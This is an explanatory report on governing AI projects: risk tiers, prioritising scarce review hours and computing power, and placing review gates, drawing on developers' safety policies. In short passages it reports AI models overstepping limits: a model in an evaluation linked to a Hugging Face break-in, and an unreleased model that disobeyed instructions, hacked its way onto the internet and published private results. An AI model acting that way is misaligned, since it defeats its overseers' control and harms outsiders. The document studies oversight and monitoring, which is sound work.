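The current guidance on model risk for American banks is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7 from 2011. Banks assess a model's *materiality* from its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output, and its purpose, such as whether it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements. More material models get more rigorous oversight. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not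 criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank has to devise its own tiers for these systems, which are changing fastest. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

The two American approaches can put the same system in different tiers. The bank regulators define model risk by adverse financial consequences, while OMB looks at effects on individuals, including their access to credit. A small lending model that wrongly turns down a few hundred applicants might be immaterial to a large bank, but a federal agency using it for loan decisions would have to treat it as high-impact. An organisation that adopts a bank's tiers should check whether they account for harm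 to individuals or only for the bank's own losses.

Hajkowicz would vary the depth of evaluation by stage as well as by project. An early evaluation covers strategic fit, major risks and a rough estimate of value, and later ones add detail as the organisation invests and learns more. This is sensible for judging returns, because little money is at stake early on, but it is sensible for safety only if the early stage can't itself cause harm. A trial of a staff rota tool meets that condition, but a small RL experiment with a frontier model and internet access doesn't, however little it costs.

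For organisations starting from scratch, AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* recommends a simple matrix that matches each risk tier to required documents, human review or executive approval. It also suggests using past cases as examples so that different teams classify projects consistently. Those examples probably matter more than the wording of the criteria, since two teams can easily interpret a phrase like "significant effect" differently.

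### Where OpenAI looked first

Before August 2026, OpenAI most closely monitored the work it considered riskiest: frontier RL training runs and internal deployments of frontier models. These could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Capabilities and access are the right things to consider, but some of the work OpenAI left unmonitored also involved tools.

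The company then made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The old approach relied on judging which kinds of work were dangerous, whereas the new rule depends mostly on tool use and model capability, which are much easier to check.

The gap in monitoring may not have caused the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI describes both in the same announcement without claiming that one led to the other, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards are "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The alert that OpenAI's staff received in June also shows that some of the relevant work was being monitored.

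The episode still exposes a weakness in triage. When an organisation doesn't monitor the work it considers safer, it collects no evidence that could prove it wrong. Its records look the same whether the low tier has no problems or has problems that nobody has looked for. Every tier therefore needs some observation, even if only the spot checks described above. The new rule is also a form of triage, because OpenAI still has to choose where to draw the line. If a model slightly weaker than Sol turns out to be dangerous with the right tools, the same problem will return.

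### How tiering fails

Project teams have a reason to prefer a low tier, because the high tier means 78 more hours of questions and a longer wait. A team could split a project that needs 80 hours of review into four small ones (a dataset, a fine-tune, a tool connection and a trial with customers) and get through with eight hours. This can happen unintentionally, since teams often divide work that way anyway. The remedy is to define projects by purpose, as Bodkin and colleagues do for audits, and to assign the tier based on what the pieces will become together.

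Projects can also stay too long in a stage that gets little review. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency tracks them centrally. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reports that most federal AI uses are still in pre-deployment or pilot phases. Most of those are presumably real trials, but if an agency keeps extending a pilot, the system can serve the public for years under rules meant for an experiment, so someone has to check the end dates.

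Self-assessment is a harder problem because the project team usually knows the system best. In the federal inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that fell into a category OMB presumes to be high-impact but that they judged not to be, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Many of these judgements may be correct, since a tool can operate in a hospital without being a principal basis for anyone's care. OMB requires a written explanation for each judgement, and the chief AI officer can overturn it. However, FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in which uses they disclosed as high-impact and that their compliance plans differed widely. Some variation is expected because agencies do different work, but we would also see variation if the label depended partly on who filled in the form.

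A reasonable compromise is for the team to supply the facts and someone else to assign the tier. According to the Federal Reserve, that person needs enough expertise to criticise the work, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed.

Even if every project is in the right tier, the small risks of low-tier projects add up, as in the earlier example of fifty projects, and the projects may also fail together. Suppose each of 20 low-tier projects has a 0.5% chance of a harmful failure in a year. If the failures are independent, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one, and when that happens staff will nearly always face only one. If all 20 run on the same base model and fail only through a fault in that model, there is a 0.5% chance that all 20 fail together. Each project's risk and the average number of failures are the same in both cases, so reviewing projects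 one at a time won't reveal the difference. A hospital that loses its transcription, scan sorting, billing and appointments on the same morning won't have enough staff to do all four jobs by hand.

Reid and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem with human employees, who don't all make the same mistake at the same moment, as agents launched from one specification can.

Low-tier systems can also become dangerous when someone connects them. An agent that reads emails from the public may be harmless if it can't access anything sensitive, and an agent that looks up customer records may be harmless if only staff can instruct it. But if the email agent can pass requests to the records agent, a stranger may be able to get customer records by sending an email. Reviewing each project separately would not reveal this, which is why Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation has to govern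 the system of agents as a whole.

The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as individually, looking for models that depend on each other or share data, assumptions or methods. A register makes this fairly easy to start, because staff can sort the entries by base model and by access, then treat each cluster as a project with its own tier. If all 20 low-tier projects share a model, one 80-hour review of that model covers what they have in common. That review, the spot checks and the second look at each tier bring the quarter's total to 972 hours. The team has 900, so one high-tier project will have to wait.

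## Choosing among projects that need the same reviewers

Risk tiers settle how long each review should take, but managers still have to decide which project waits when the hours run out.

Suppose each project *i* has a value vᵢ and needs hᵢ review hours and cᵢ units of computing power. Managers want the group of projects with the highest total value that fits within the H hours and K units they have:

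maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ hᵢxᵢ ≤ H and Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ K

Here xᵢ is 1 if project *i* goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematicians call this a *knapsack problem* because a hiker packing under a weight limit faces the same choice.

### Value per review hour

Take five invented projects that compete for 100 review hours, with value in units of $100,000:

| Project | Value | Review hours | Value per hour |
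|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 1.13 |
| D | 20 | 15 | 1.33 |
| E | 12 | 5 | 2.40 |

Assume for now that computing power is plentiful. A manager who ranks the projects by value picks A and B, which use all 100 review hours and are worth 110. A manager who ranks them by value per review hour picks E, D, B and C, which also use 100 hours but are worth 127. A is the most valuable project, but it has the lowest value per review hour. The 60 hours it needs would be enough to review C, D and E, which are worth 77 together.

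Ranking by value per hour works here because those four projects happen to fill the 100 hours exactly. If the team had only 95 hours, the ranking would select E, D and B, which take 60 hours and have a total value of 82. Neither C nor A would fit in the remaining 35 hours. The best choice would be B, C and D, with a total value of 115, even though it leaves out E, the project with the highest value per hour. Managers should use the ranking as a starting point and then compare combinations. Five projects have only 32 combinations, and ordinary software can solve the problem for forty.

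A limit on computing power can change the answer again. Suppose the organisation has 100 units and projects A to E need 30, 50, 40, 25 and 5 respectively. B, C, D and E together would need 120, so the best choice within both limits is A and B. The rest of this example assumes that review hours run out first.

The team can use the same arithmetic to value extra reviewer time. With 120 hours instead of 100, it could review A, B, D and E, worth 142 units in total. The extra 20 hours would add 15 units, or $1.5 million, which is a useful figure to show whoever sets the hiring budget.

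### What a small risk does to the choice

Now suppose C has a probability *p* of causing an accident that the organisation estimates would cost 3,000 units, or $300 million. The expected cost is 3,000*p*, so B, C, D and E are together worth 127 − 3,000*p*. The best choice without C is A and B, worth 110, since B, D and E would be worth 82 and leave 40 hours unused. The two choices are equal when 3,000*p* = 17, or *p* is about 0.57%. Above that, A and B are again the best choice.

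At that point C still has an expected value of 28, and it would be worth doing on its own until *p* reached 1.5%. It drops out because the reviewers' time would produce more value on other projects. D and E drop out too, although nothing about them has changed.

Nobody can estimate *p* precisely enough to use this threshold directly. An organisation relying on experience alone would need about 530 comparable projects without such an accident before it could be 95% confident that *p* was below 0.57%. Few developers could have that many, and each new model makes the old projects less comparable. If the organisation asks experts instead, one might estimate 0.2%, which makes the choice that includes C worth 121, and another 2%, which makes it worth 67. The loss of 3,000 is also a guess. The threshold would be 1.7% if the loss were 1,000 and 0.17% if it were 10,000.

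However, managers may not need a precise estimate, because wrongly including C would lose more than wrongly leaving it out. If they leave C out and its risk is really 0.2%, they lose 11 units. If they include it and its risk is really 2%, they lose 43. When both estimates are equally likely to be right, the average risk is 1.1% and the expected harm is 33 units, which is more than C's benefit, so they should leave C out. One credible high estimate can therefore be enough to justify leaving a project out.

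This also assumes that A and B are harmless. If A had probability *q* of causing the same accident, C would lose its place only if *p* exceeded *q* by 0.57 percentage points. Managers who drop a project for safety reasons therefore need to assess the risks of its replacement just as carefully.

### Charges, vetoes and risk budgets

Subtracting 3,000*p* from the value of C is a *charge* for risk. It lets managers compare a slightly risky project with a slightly less valuable one, using whatever information they have about the size of the risk. But a high enough return can outweigh any risk, and C's owner can get the project approved by persuading someone that *p* is 0.5% instead of 0.6%.

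Many organisations apply a looser version of the charge by making safety one column in a scorecard, but that column may carry much less information than it appears to. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describe how a global bank chose among ten platforms for building AI agents. A panel of technical and business staff watched demonstrations and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, including planning, memory and explainability. Scores on eight of the nine criteria had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. The likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score, and the paper estimates that the nine criteria amounted to about one and a half independent measures. Good vendors may simply be good at everything, and there were only ten platforms.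 Still, if people who liked a demonstration score safety at the same meeting, that score will probably follow the rest. Ali and colleagues recommend separate sessions or specialist panels, with specific evidence for each criterion.

A *veto* removes a project before anyone adds up its score. The rule might be that no project goes ahead if it could plausibly cause an accident with losses above 1,000 units, unless the team shows that the system lacks the ability or access to do so. This rule would exclude C and lose at most 17 units, or 13% of the total value. Reviewers only have to decide whether the rule excludes a project, and no revenue forecast can overturn the veto. Ali and colleagues propose the same order for buying agent platforms, which must meet governance requirements before they are scored.

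The drawback is that a veto treats a 0.01% risk and a 5% risk alike. It also depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "plausibly", because someone with enough imagination can describe how almost any project might cause a catastrophe. If reviewers apply the veto strictly, they will block nearly everything, and managers will soon stop listening to them. Projects just below the threshold are not penalised for their risk, and an organisation can approve any number of them.

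A *risk budget* limits the total risk from all of an organisation's projects. Ten projects with independent 1% risks of an accident have a 9.6% chance of at least one. An organisation might decide to accept no more than a 3% chance a year across all its projects and count each project's risk against that limit. If a team cuts its project's risk from 1% to 0.3%, it leaves room for other projects, so their managers have a reason to help.

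Budgets need the same estimates that nobody can make precisely, and teams will argue over them. Managers may also treat an unused allowance as permission to take more risk. The total risk depends on how the projects are connected, as it did for the 20 low-tier projects on one base model. If half of each project's 1% risk came from a model that all ten shared, the chance of at least one accident would fall to 5.4%, but the chance of ten at once would rise from practically zero to one in 200.

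A budget that limited only the chance of at least one accident would therefore reward an organisation for building everything on one model. A better rule is to add up the individual risks, which gives 10% here. The chance of at least one accident can't be higher than that sum, however the projects are connected. The organisation also needs a separate limit on how much can fail through any single model.

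An organization can use different methods for different kinds of harm. A veto makes most sense for catastrophic or permanent harm, where there is little data and underestimating the risk could be disastrous. Refunds and outages happen often enough for records to give a decent estimate, so a charge works well for them. Projects that pass the veto still have some chance of doing serious harm, and a rough budget helps track the sum of those chances.

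### Other criteria for choosing

The value column in the table doesn't account for what happens after a mistake. If staff could detect C's accident quickly and undo 90% of the damage, the loss would be 300 units instead of 3,000, and the threshold would rise from 0.57% to 5.7%. The organisation would then need only about 52 clean trials to be confident that C was below the threshold, which is feasible. Reversibility therefore reduces the harm from an accident and makes the risk easier to judge. The objection is that teams overstate how reversible their systems are. A developer can switch off a chatbot in a minute, but it can't easily withdraw a system that a hospital has rebuilt its rota around. Even when the damage can be undone, people are harmed in the meantime.

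A developer that counted only the tenth of the damage it would have to pay for would also arrive at 5.7%, but the harm would be just as large. This is the main argument for counting harm to outsiders in full. Their gains should count too, or the developer will reject projects that outsiders would have wanted. The harms are hard to value, though, especially when they fall on people the developer knows little about. It helps to identify the people affected and then count both their gains and their harms.

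Some projects are worth more than their direct return because they make other projects safer. If D were a tool that saved reviewers 10 hours a month, it would make up for its own 15 review hours in six weeks, and four months later it would have freed enough time to review another project the size of B. However, nearly any improvement could be labeled "safety research". Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer and also easier to sell. A fair test is whether the team can say which risk the project would reduce, and by roughly when.

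The information a project would provide can be valued in a similar way. Suppose the two experts who put C's risk at 0.2% and 2% are equally likely to be right. Without more information, managers should choose A and B, worth 110. If a small trial could show which expert was right, they would choose B, C, D and E half the time and A and B the other half, for an average of 115.5. The trial is therefore worth up to 5.5 units. If its result couldn't change the choice, it would be worth nothing for this purpose.

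In August 2026 OpenAI put this kind of learning ahead of scale. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it ran smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The argument against giving projects credit for learning is that developers learn something from every project, and some of what they learn, such as how to make a model better at breaking into computers, adds to the danger.

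Managers can also approve a project in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. Suppose A's value of 60 is an average, because A has a 30% chance of being worth 200 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Suppose also that a trial needing 15 of its 60 review hours would show which. A then always uses 15 hours but uses the other 45 only 30% of the time, for an average of 28.5. Its value per hour rises from 1.0 to 2.1, which moves it from last place to second.

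Hajkowicz recommends this way of thinking, known as real options analysis, for highly uncertain projects. His checklist also covers whether there is a plan for stopping the project and whether advances in AI could make it obsolete before it delivers its benefits. The calculation for A depends on managers stopping it if the trial fails, which organisations often find difficult. If the trial succeeds, A needs 45 hours at short notice. Waiting for more information also has disadvantages, and a cautious committee can use the need for more information as a reason never to commit.

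The last criterion is how much later review a project will need. Suppose every approved project needs monthly follow-up equal to a tenth of its original review hours. A team with 100 hours a month that spends all its remaining hours reviewing new projects will spend more than half its time on follow-up by the eighth month, unless some projects end. A hospital choosing between two systems of equal value should therefore prefer the one whose supplier changes the underlying model less often. This criterion deserves limited weight, because nobody can forecast review needs well a year ahead, and the systems that need the most follow-up tend to be the ones people use most. Hajkowicz also suggests asking whether a simpler solution without AI would work as well; such a solution would need no AI review.

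### Can people weigh these things early?

These judgements are hard to make from a project description alone, but one small experiment suggests that people can make some of them quickly. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 professionals with experience of AI development and divided them into four teams. They played colleagues at a fictional education company and assessed six ideas for AI products. The recruitment material didn't mention ethics.

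A one-page card for each idea described what the system would do, what data it would use, who would pay for it, who would use it and who else it would affect. Participants first rated the ideas individually on 15 questions about demand, cost, likely errors, misuse and harm. Each team then placed the ideas on a grid of risk against benefit. Rating and discussing all six ideas took 50 minutes, or about half an hour of staff time per idea.

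All four teams rated the same two ideas as high risk and low benefit: a system that would grade teachers using classroom video, test scores and student evaluations, and one that would watch pupils' faces and eyes for signs of cheating in exams. The teams generally favoured a career adviser and a programming tutor.

Participants expected the teacher system to be of medium or high benefit to school administrators, who would be paying for it, but they rejected it because of the risk to teachers, who would neither pay for it nor use it. They also thought that teachers would resist it, that it would be biased, and that it would cost too much to run. Because the teams had both ethical and commercial objections, the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected an unfair system that was profitable.

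Teams agreed quickly about risk but argued longer about benefit, mostly over who would receive it. This mildly supports using vetoes, which need agreement only about risk. Participants also kept trying to improve the ideas instead of just ranking them. For example, they proposed turning an automatic essay marker into a tool that showed teachers sample essays for comparison. Scoring each project as if it were fixed would miss changes like this, which can sometimes remove a risk without a trade-off.

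The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Jung and colleagues wrote the ideas and based the risky ones on a database of AI incidents, so some of them may have been easy to reject. There was no comparison group that chose without the cards and the grid, so we can't tell how much the method helped. Nobody built any of the products, and seven of the 15 participants worked in user experience, a field that trains people to think about the people a product affects.

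Comparing several ideas at once probably matters more than the grid. Jung and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated a design higher, and hesitated more to criticise it, when they saw it alone. An organisation that considers projects one at a time is likely to judge each too generously.

Most participants said that in their real jobs they did not help decide which new products to build. The few who did said board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of ambitious projects that followed market trends.

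### Why the top-ranked project disappoints

Choosing the project with the highest estimated value favours projects whose value was overestimated, even when the estimates are honest and careful. Suppose ten projects are each worth 50, and the estimates of their value are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65, so a manager who funds that project will expect about 65 and get 50. If the standard deviation is 20, the highest estimate will average about 81.

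James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It gets worse with more candidates and noisier estimates, both of which are common when choosing AI projects. Hajkowicz cites estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver what they intended, and he considers poor initial choices a primary cause. The curse could explain some of those failures even where the people choosing were competent.

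In practice projects do differ in value, so the top-ranked one probably is better than average, just by less than it seems. The standard correction moves each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind:

adjusted estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value of such projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. The formula assumes that true values and errors are normally distributed. If m is 50 and τ is 10, a new research idea with an estimate of 70 and a σ of 20 falls to 54. A routine product with an estimate of 62 and a σ of 5 falls only to about 60, so it ranks higher.

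Choosing m and τ requires records of how past projects turned out, which many organisations don't keep. The correction also counts against novel projects, which may be worth trying only for the chance of an unusually large success. Approving these projects in stages, as with A, is better than funding them because of an optimistic estimate.

The curse also affects review hours. When managers rank projects by value per hour, those with underestimated hours tend to rise to the top. If E really needs 10 hours instead of 5, its value per hour falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and the 100-hour plan needs 105 hours.

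The effect is worse for safety. Suppose ten projects each have a true accident risk of 1%, but reviewers estimate half of them at 0.33% and half at 3%. An organisation that approves everything below 0.57% would approve the five projects whose risk was underestimated. Its records would show a combined risk of about 1.7%, when the true figure is about 5%, so a risk budget based on those records would understate the risk by a factor of three.

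The simplest remedy is a second estimate for each project on the shortlist, from someone who hasn't seen the first. The new estimate doesn't have the same bias, because its errors didn't affect which projects were shortlisted. The projects that look surprisingly safe are a sensible place to start.

Another remedy is to ignore small differences in rank. When Ali and colleagues changed the weights on the bank's nine criteria, first to favour governance and then to favour developers, the ten platforms stayed in the same three groups but changed places within them. The top group scored between 61.7 and 69.2, and the next best platform scored 43.0. The weights can't explain a gap that large, though the vendors' skill at demonstrations might explain part of it. Within a group, the scores can't reliably separate the projects, so managers could reasonably choose by how easily a project can be reversed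 or how much review it needs.

### How developers divide computing power

Most public information about how AI developers choose among projects concerns computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. The estimate combines press reports with Epoch AI's calculations of training costs, and covers one company in one year.

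Senior management decides much of how resources are divided among projects. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models, wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data. People close to him said that the leadership refused him more staff and computing, and he left in January 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the criticism and said long-term research still got most of the company's computing, including hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Neither side gave figures that would settle the disagreement.

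In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman ranks a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems first among OpenAI's products. He says the company doesn't have enough computing power even for those two. It has stopped working on video generation. OpenAI is ranking projects by value and applying a cut-off, as in the choice of A and B. This method is easy to explain, but it can miss small projects like E that would take very little from the top-ranked ones.

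*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes what can go wrong when projects share a limited resource. At Ai2, a non-profit research institute, about 150 researchers share thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, and at any moment they request two to three times as many as it has. Researchers used to set a priority for each job, and eventually every job that ran was marked "high". Some also ran empty jobs to hold GPUs for later. When Ai2 gave important projects their own GPUs, some sat idle whenever those teams weren't ready to use them. Ai2 compares this to solving a knapsack problem by hand while the items keep changing.

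It now sets budgets instead. Leaders decide what share of GPU time each research effort should get before the jobs exist, and managers divide their share among projects and people. The argument for this is that people can debate in advance how much a line of research matters, even though nobody can predict which experiment will need GPUs in March.

If project teams could mark their own work as urgent, they would probably overstate its urgency here too, and a similar budget might help. Each research area could have a share of the review hours, while reviewers decide how many each project needs. A team that submitted careless work would then use up its own area's share.

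Reviewers are harder to lend between teams than GPUs. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) explain in *No Idle GPUs* that Runway, which makes video models, reserves GPUs for each team, lends out the idle ones and takes them back when the owners need them. This raised the share of GPUs in use by more than 20 percentage points. Reclaiming them can take 20 to 30 minutes, and borrowers have to save their work often. But a biologist can't fill in for a security engineer, and a reviewer who interrupts a review may have to reread much of the material.

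### What happens when a project loses its place

Resources freed by restricting one project are used elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rare measurement of this. In the week after the company restricted Astra to more secure environments on 7 August, the GPUs allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had about a quarter of the GPUs before the change and a tenth afterwards, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

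OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to other models, and says that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". One week at one company isn't much evidence, and the figures cover only the RL workloads it analysed. But the same thing should happen wherever computing is scarce and ideas are plentiful. Restricting a dangerous project reduces the risk from that project, but its replacements bring their own risks and need reviewers too. In the five-project example, dropping C saves no review hours, because A and B also use all 100.

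The secure environments were also scarce, since engineers had to adapt each workload before moving it. When OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, it was in effect choosing by value per hour, counting the effect on other projects. Research on monitoring and model behaviour can produce the tools and evidence that other projects need before they restart, so delaying it by a week may delay everything else. Moving this work first also keeps safety researchers working on the newest model, whose faults they most need to understand.

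The company had worked in a similar order in July. After it shut down and then partly restored the service that RL training used, most of the computing for Astra-class RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures.

One reasonable objection to putting safety work first is that it can itself be dangerous, since researchers may lower a model's safeguards or encourage it to misbehave to study the result. The incident that led to these restrictions happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's ordering partly addresses this, because safety projects got earlier access to the secure environments but still had to use them. Another objection is that favoring safety work encourages teams to relabel their projects, much as Ai2's researchers marked every job as high priority. OpenAI has not published how it decided which workloads counted as safety and alignment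 work, or how much computing they received.

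## Placing review gates and fixing the criteria in advance

A project chosen from the ranking still has to pass reviews as the work goes on. By then the team has spent money and promised a release date, and nearly everyone involved has a reason to interpret a disappointing result favorably. Reviewers are in a stronger position if someone set the criteria before the work began.

### What a gate needs

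An organisation has to write down five things about each gate: where in the project it comes, what evidence reviewers will look at, the rule that turns the evidence into a decision, who decides, and what happens if the review is late. The sample register listed an RL run on coding tasks whose next gate was internal use. Its entry might read:

| Part of the gate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Before anyone outside the training team uses the model |
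| Evidence | Scores on hacking tests, monitor alerts during the run, the security team's attempts to break out of the training environment |
| Rule | Go if the scores are below the level set in January, reviewers can explain every serious alert, and every escape attempt failed |
| Decider | Head of evaluations |
| Default if late | No internal use |

The default, meaning what happens to a project when its review isn't finished on time, is easy to forget and matters most when reviewers are short of time. In the simple queue model used earlier, if the average time in review is W months, a share e^(−1/W) of reviews take longer than one month. If gates open automatically after a month, a team at 80% of capacity, where the average review time is one month, would let 37% of projects through before anyone had finished reviewing them. At 95% of capacity, the average is four months and 78% of projects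 would go through this way, without anyone having decided to stop reviewing most projects. If gates stay closed until the review is finished, overload delays projects instead, and their owners will complain to the managers who can hire reviewers or cut projects.

Keeping a gate closed until a review is finished is harder to justify for a system already in service. If a hospital's yearly check of its scan-sorting tool runs late, switching the tool off could delay urgent scans, so going back to the last approved version is a better default.

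Where harm can happen within hours, the default response has to take effect just as quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity when an alert suggests it has breached a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June 2026 alert had counted as a likely breach under this rule, the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue would first have had to show that the alert was false.

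### From new products to models

Robert Cooper, a marketing professor, developed the usual form of review gates in the 1980s after studying why some new products succeeded and others failed. In his *stage-gate* process, a company divides development into stages, typically scoping, a business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage, senior managers check the team's results against a list of criteria. They can fund the next stage, end the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Each stage usually costs more than the one before, so the company spends little on the ideas it drops early. The bank that Ali and colleagues studied took this approach when it chose a platform for AI agents, using desk research to cut a long list to ten before watching any demonstrations.

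The process suits a product whose designers choose what it will do and which can't hurt the public before launch. An AI model can hurt the public before launch, and its developer chooses the training tasks but learns what the model can do only by testing it. Because the model's abilities change during training, a review held before the run starts can assess only a forecast, so a long run needs review gates during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misbehaviour at successive steps of reinforcement learning, partly to decide whether to continue or modify the run.

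Adding review gates to a run shortens the time a dangerous ability can go unnoticed, but each added gate helps less than the one before. Suppose a run lasts 60 days, each check takes reviewers 20 hours, and a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear on any day. With a single check at the end, the ability goes unnoticed for 30 days on average. Two evenly spaced checks cut that to 15 days, four to 7.5 and five to 6. The second check therefore saves 15 days of exposure, while the fifth takes the same 20 hours and saves 1.5 days. Real abilities may well arrive in bursts, which is an argument for also checking whenever the team changes the tasks or the tools.

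Harm can also start before launch, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. An unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face break-in to a plane on a test flight falling on people who were not even passengers.

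Unlike stopping a product, stopping a model project leaves behind weights that a thief can copy. A no-go at a late gate therefore doesn't remove the danger, so security has to be a condition of the early gates.

### How developers place their gates

Most developers' published policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets reaches High, and one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help reaches Critical.

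OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development.

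When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Unless OpenAI had specified the safeguards well before then, it had to decide what would be safe enough for Astra while the model was held up, under the pressure that setting criteria early should remove.

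A threshold also needs a good rule for doubtful cases. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule that out, while a high one calls for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts. OpenAI has also treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule this out. Amazon's policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold.

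The two wordings give teams opposite incentives. If testing leaves a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold, OpenAI's practice would put it under the stricter safeguards, but Amazon's wording would not require them. A team working under Amazon's wording gains by testing less, because the safeguards are required only once the danger has been demonstrated. Under OpenAI's practice, testing less makes it harder to rule the danger out. The drawback of OpenAI's practice is that some harmless models get the stricter safeguards, which use review hours that other projects need.

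Google DeepMind sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, AI research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Google DeepMind's policy has both, but Amazon's covers only deployment. A gate like Amazon's would probably not have applied to the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face incident.

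In November 2026 OpenAI added a gate that applies to every model, including one whose dangerous abilities the tests missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model can advance. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same announcement, explains why the step into internal use matters. Training environments for frontier models will have no live internet connection, but staff can give a model in internal use wider access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. A gate is most useful just before access widens, because a mistake found there has had fewer places to spread.

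Anthropic relies less on automatic triggers. Its policy now rests partly on periodic risk reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a process for reviewing models before internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints that the third version of the policy gave up the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, and that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

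Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to use its own methods to match everything that participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had found against its chemical and biological safeguards. The company set the goal in February 2026 for January 2027 and reported meeting it in October. The report is useful, but the goal doesn't require any training run to wait until it is met.

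HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the protection of model weights and raise its alignment standards. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with progress by then. In effect, this is a review gate before pretraining, with a decision-maker and a sensible default. But the only criterion is that the company is satisfied, so outsiders cannot check the decision.

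On the day that Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI proposed gates for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond each agreed level of ability. At the first level, the test would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on the shared limits that Pachocki had suggested. OpenAI would measure ability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This measure is hard to dispute and available early but, like pretraining loss, it doesn't capture the ability that RL adds.

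This table compares the triggers, counting a review as failed if it finds the safeguards inadequate:

| Developer and gate | What triggers review | What a failed review blocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model reaches the threshold, or OpenAI can't rule it out | Release; in cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same, at the higher threshold | Further development |
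| OpenAI, three stages | A model is about to enter internal or external use | The move to that stage |
| OpenAI, proposed for RL | A frontier RL run is about to continue | The rest of the run |
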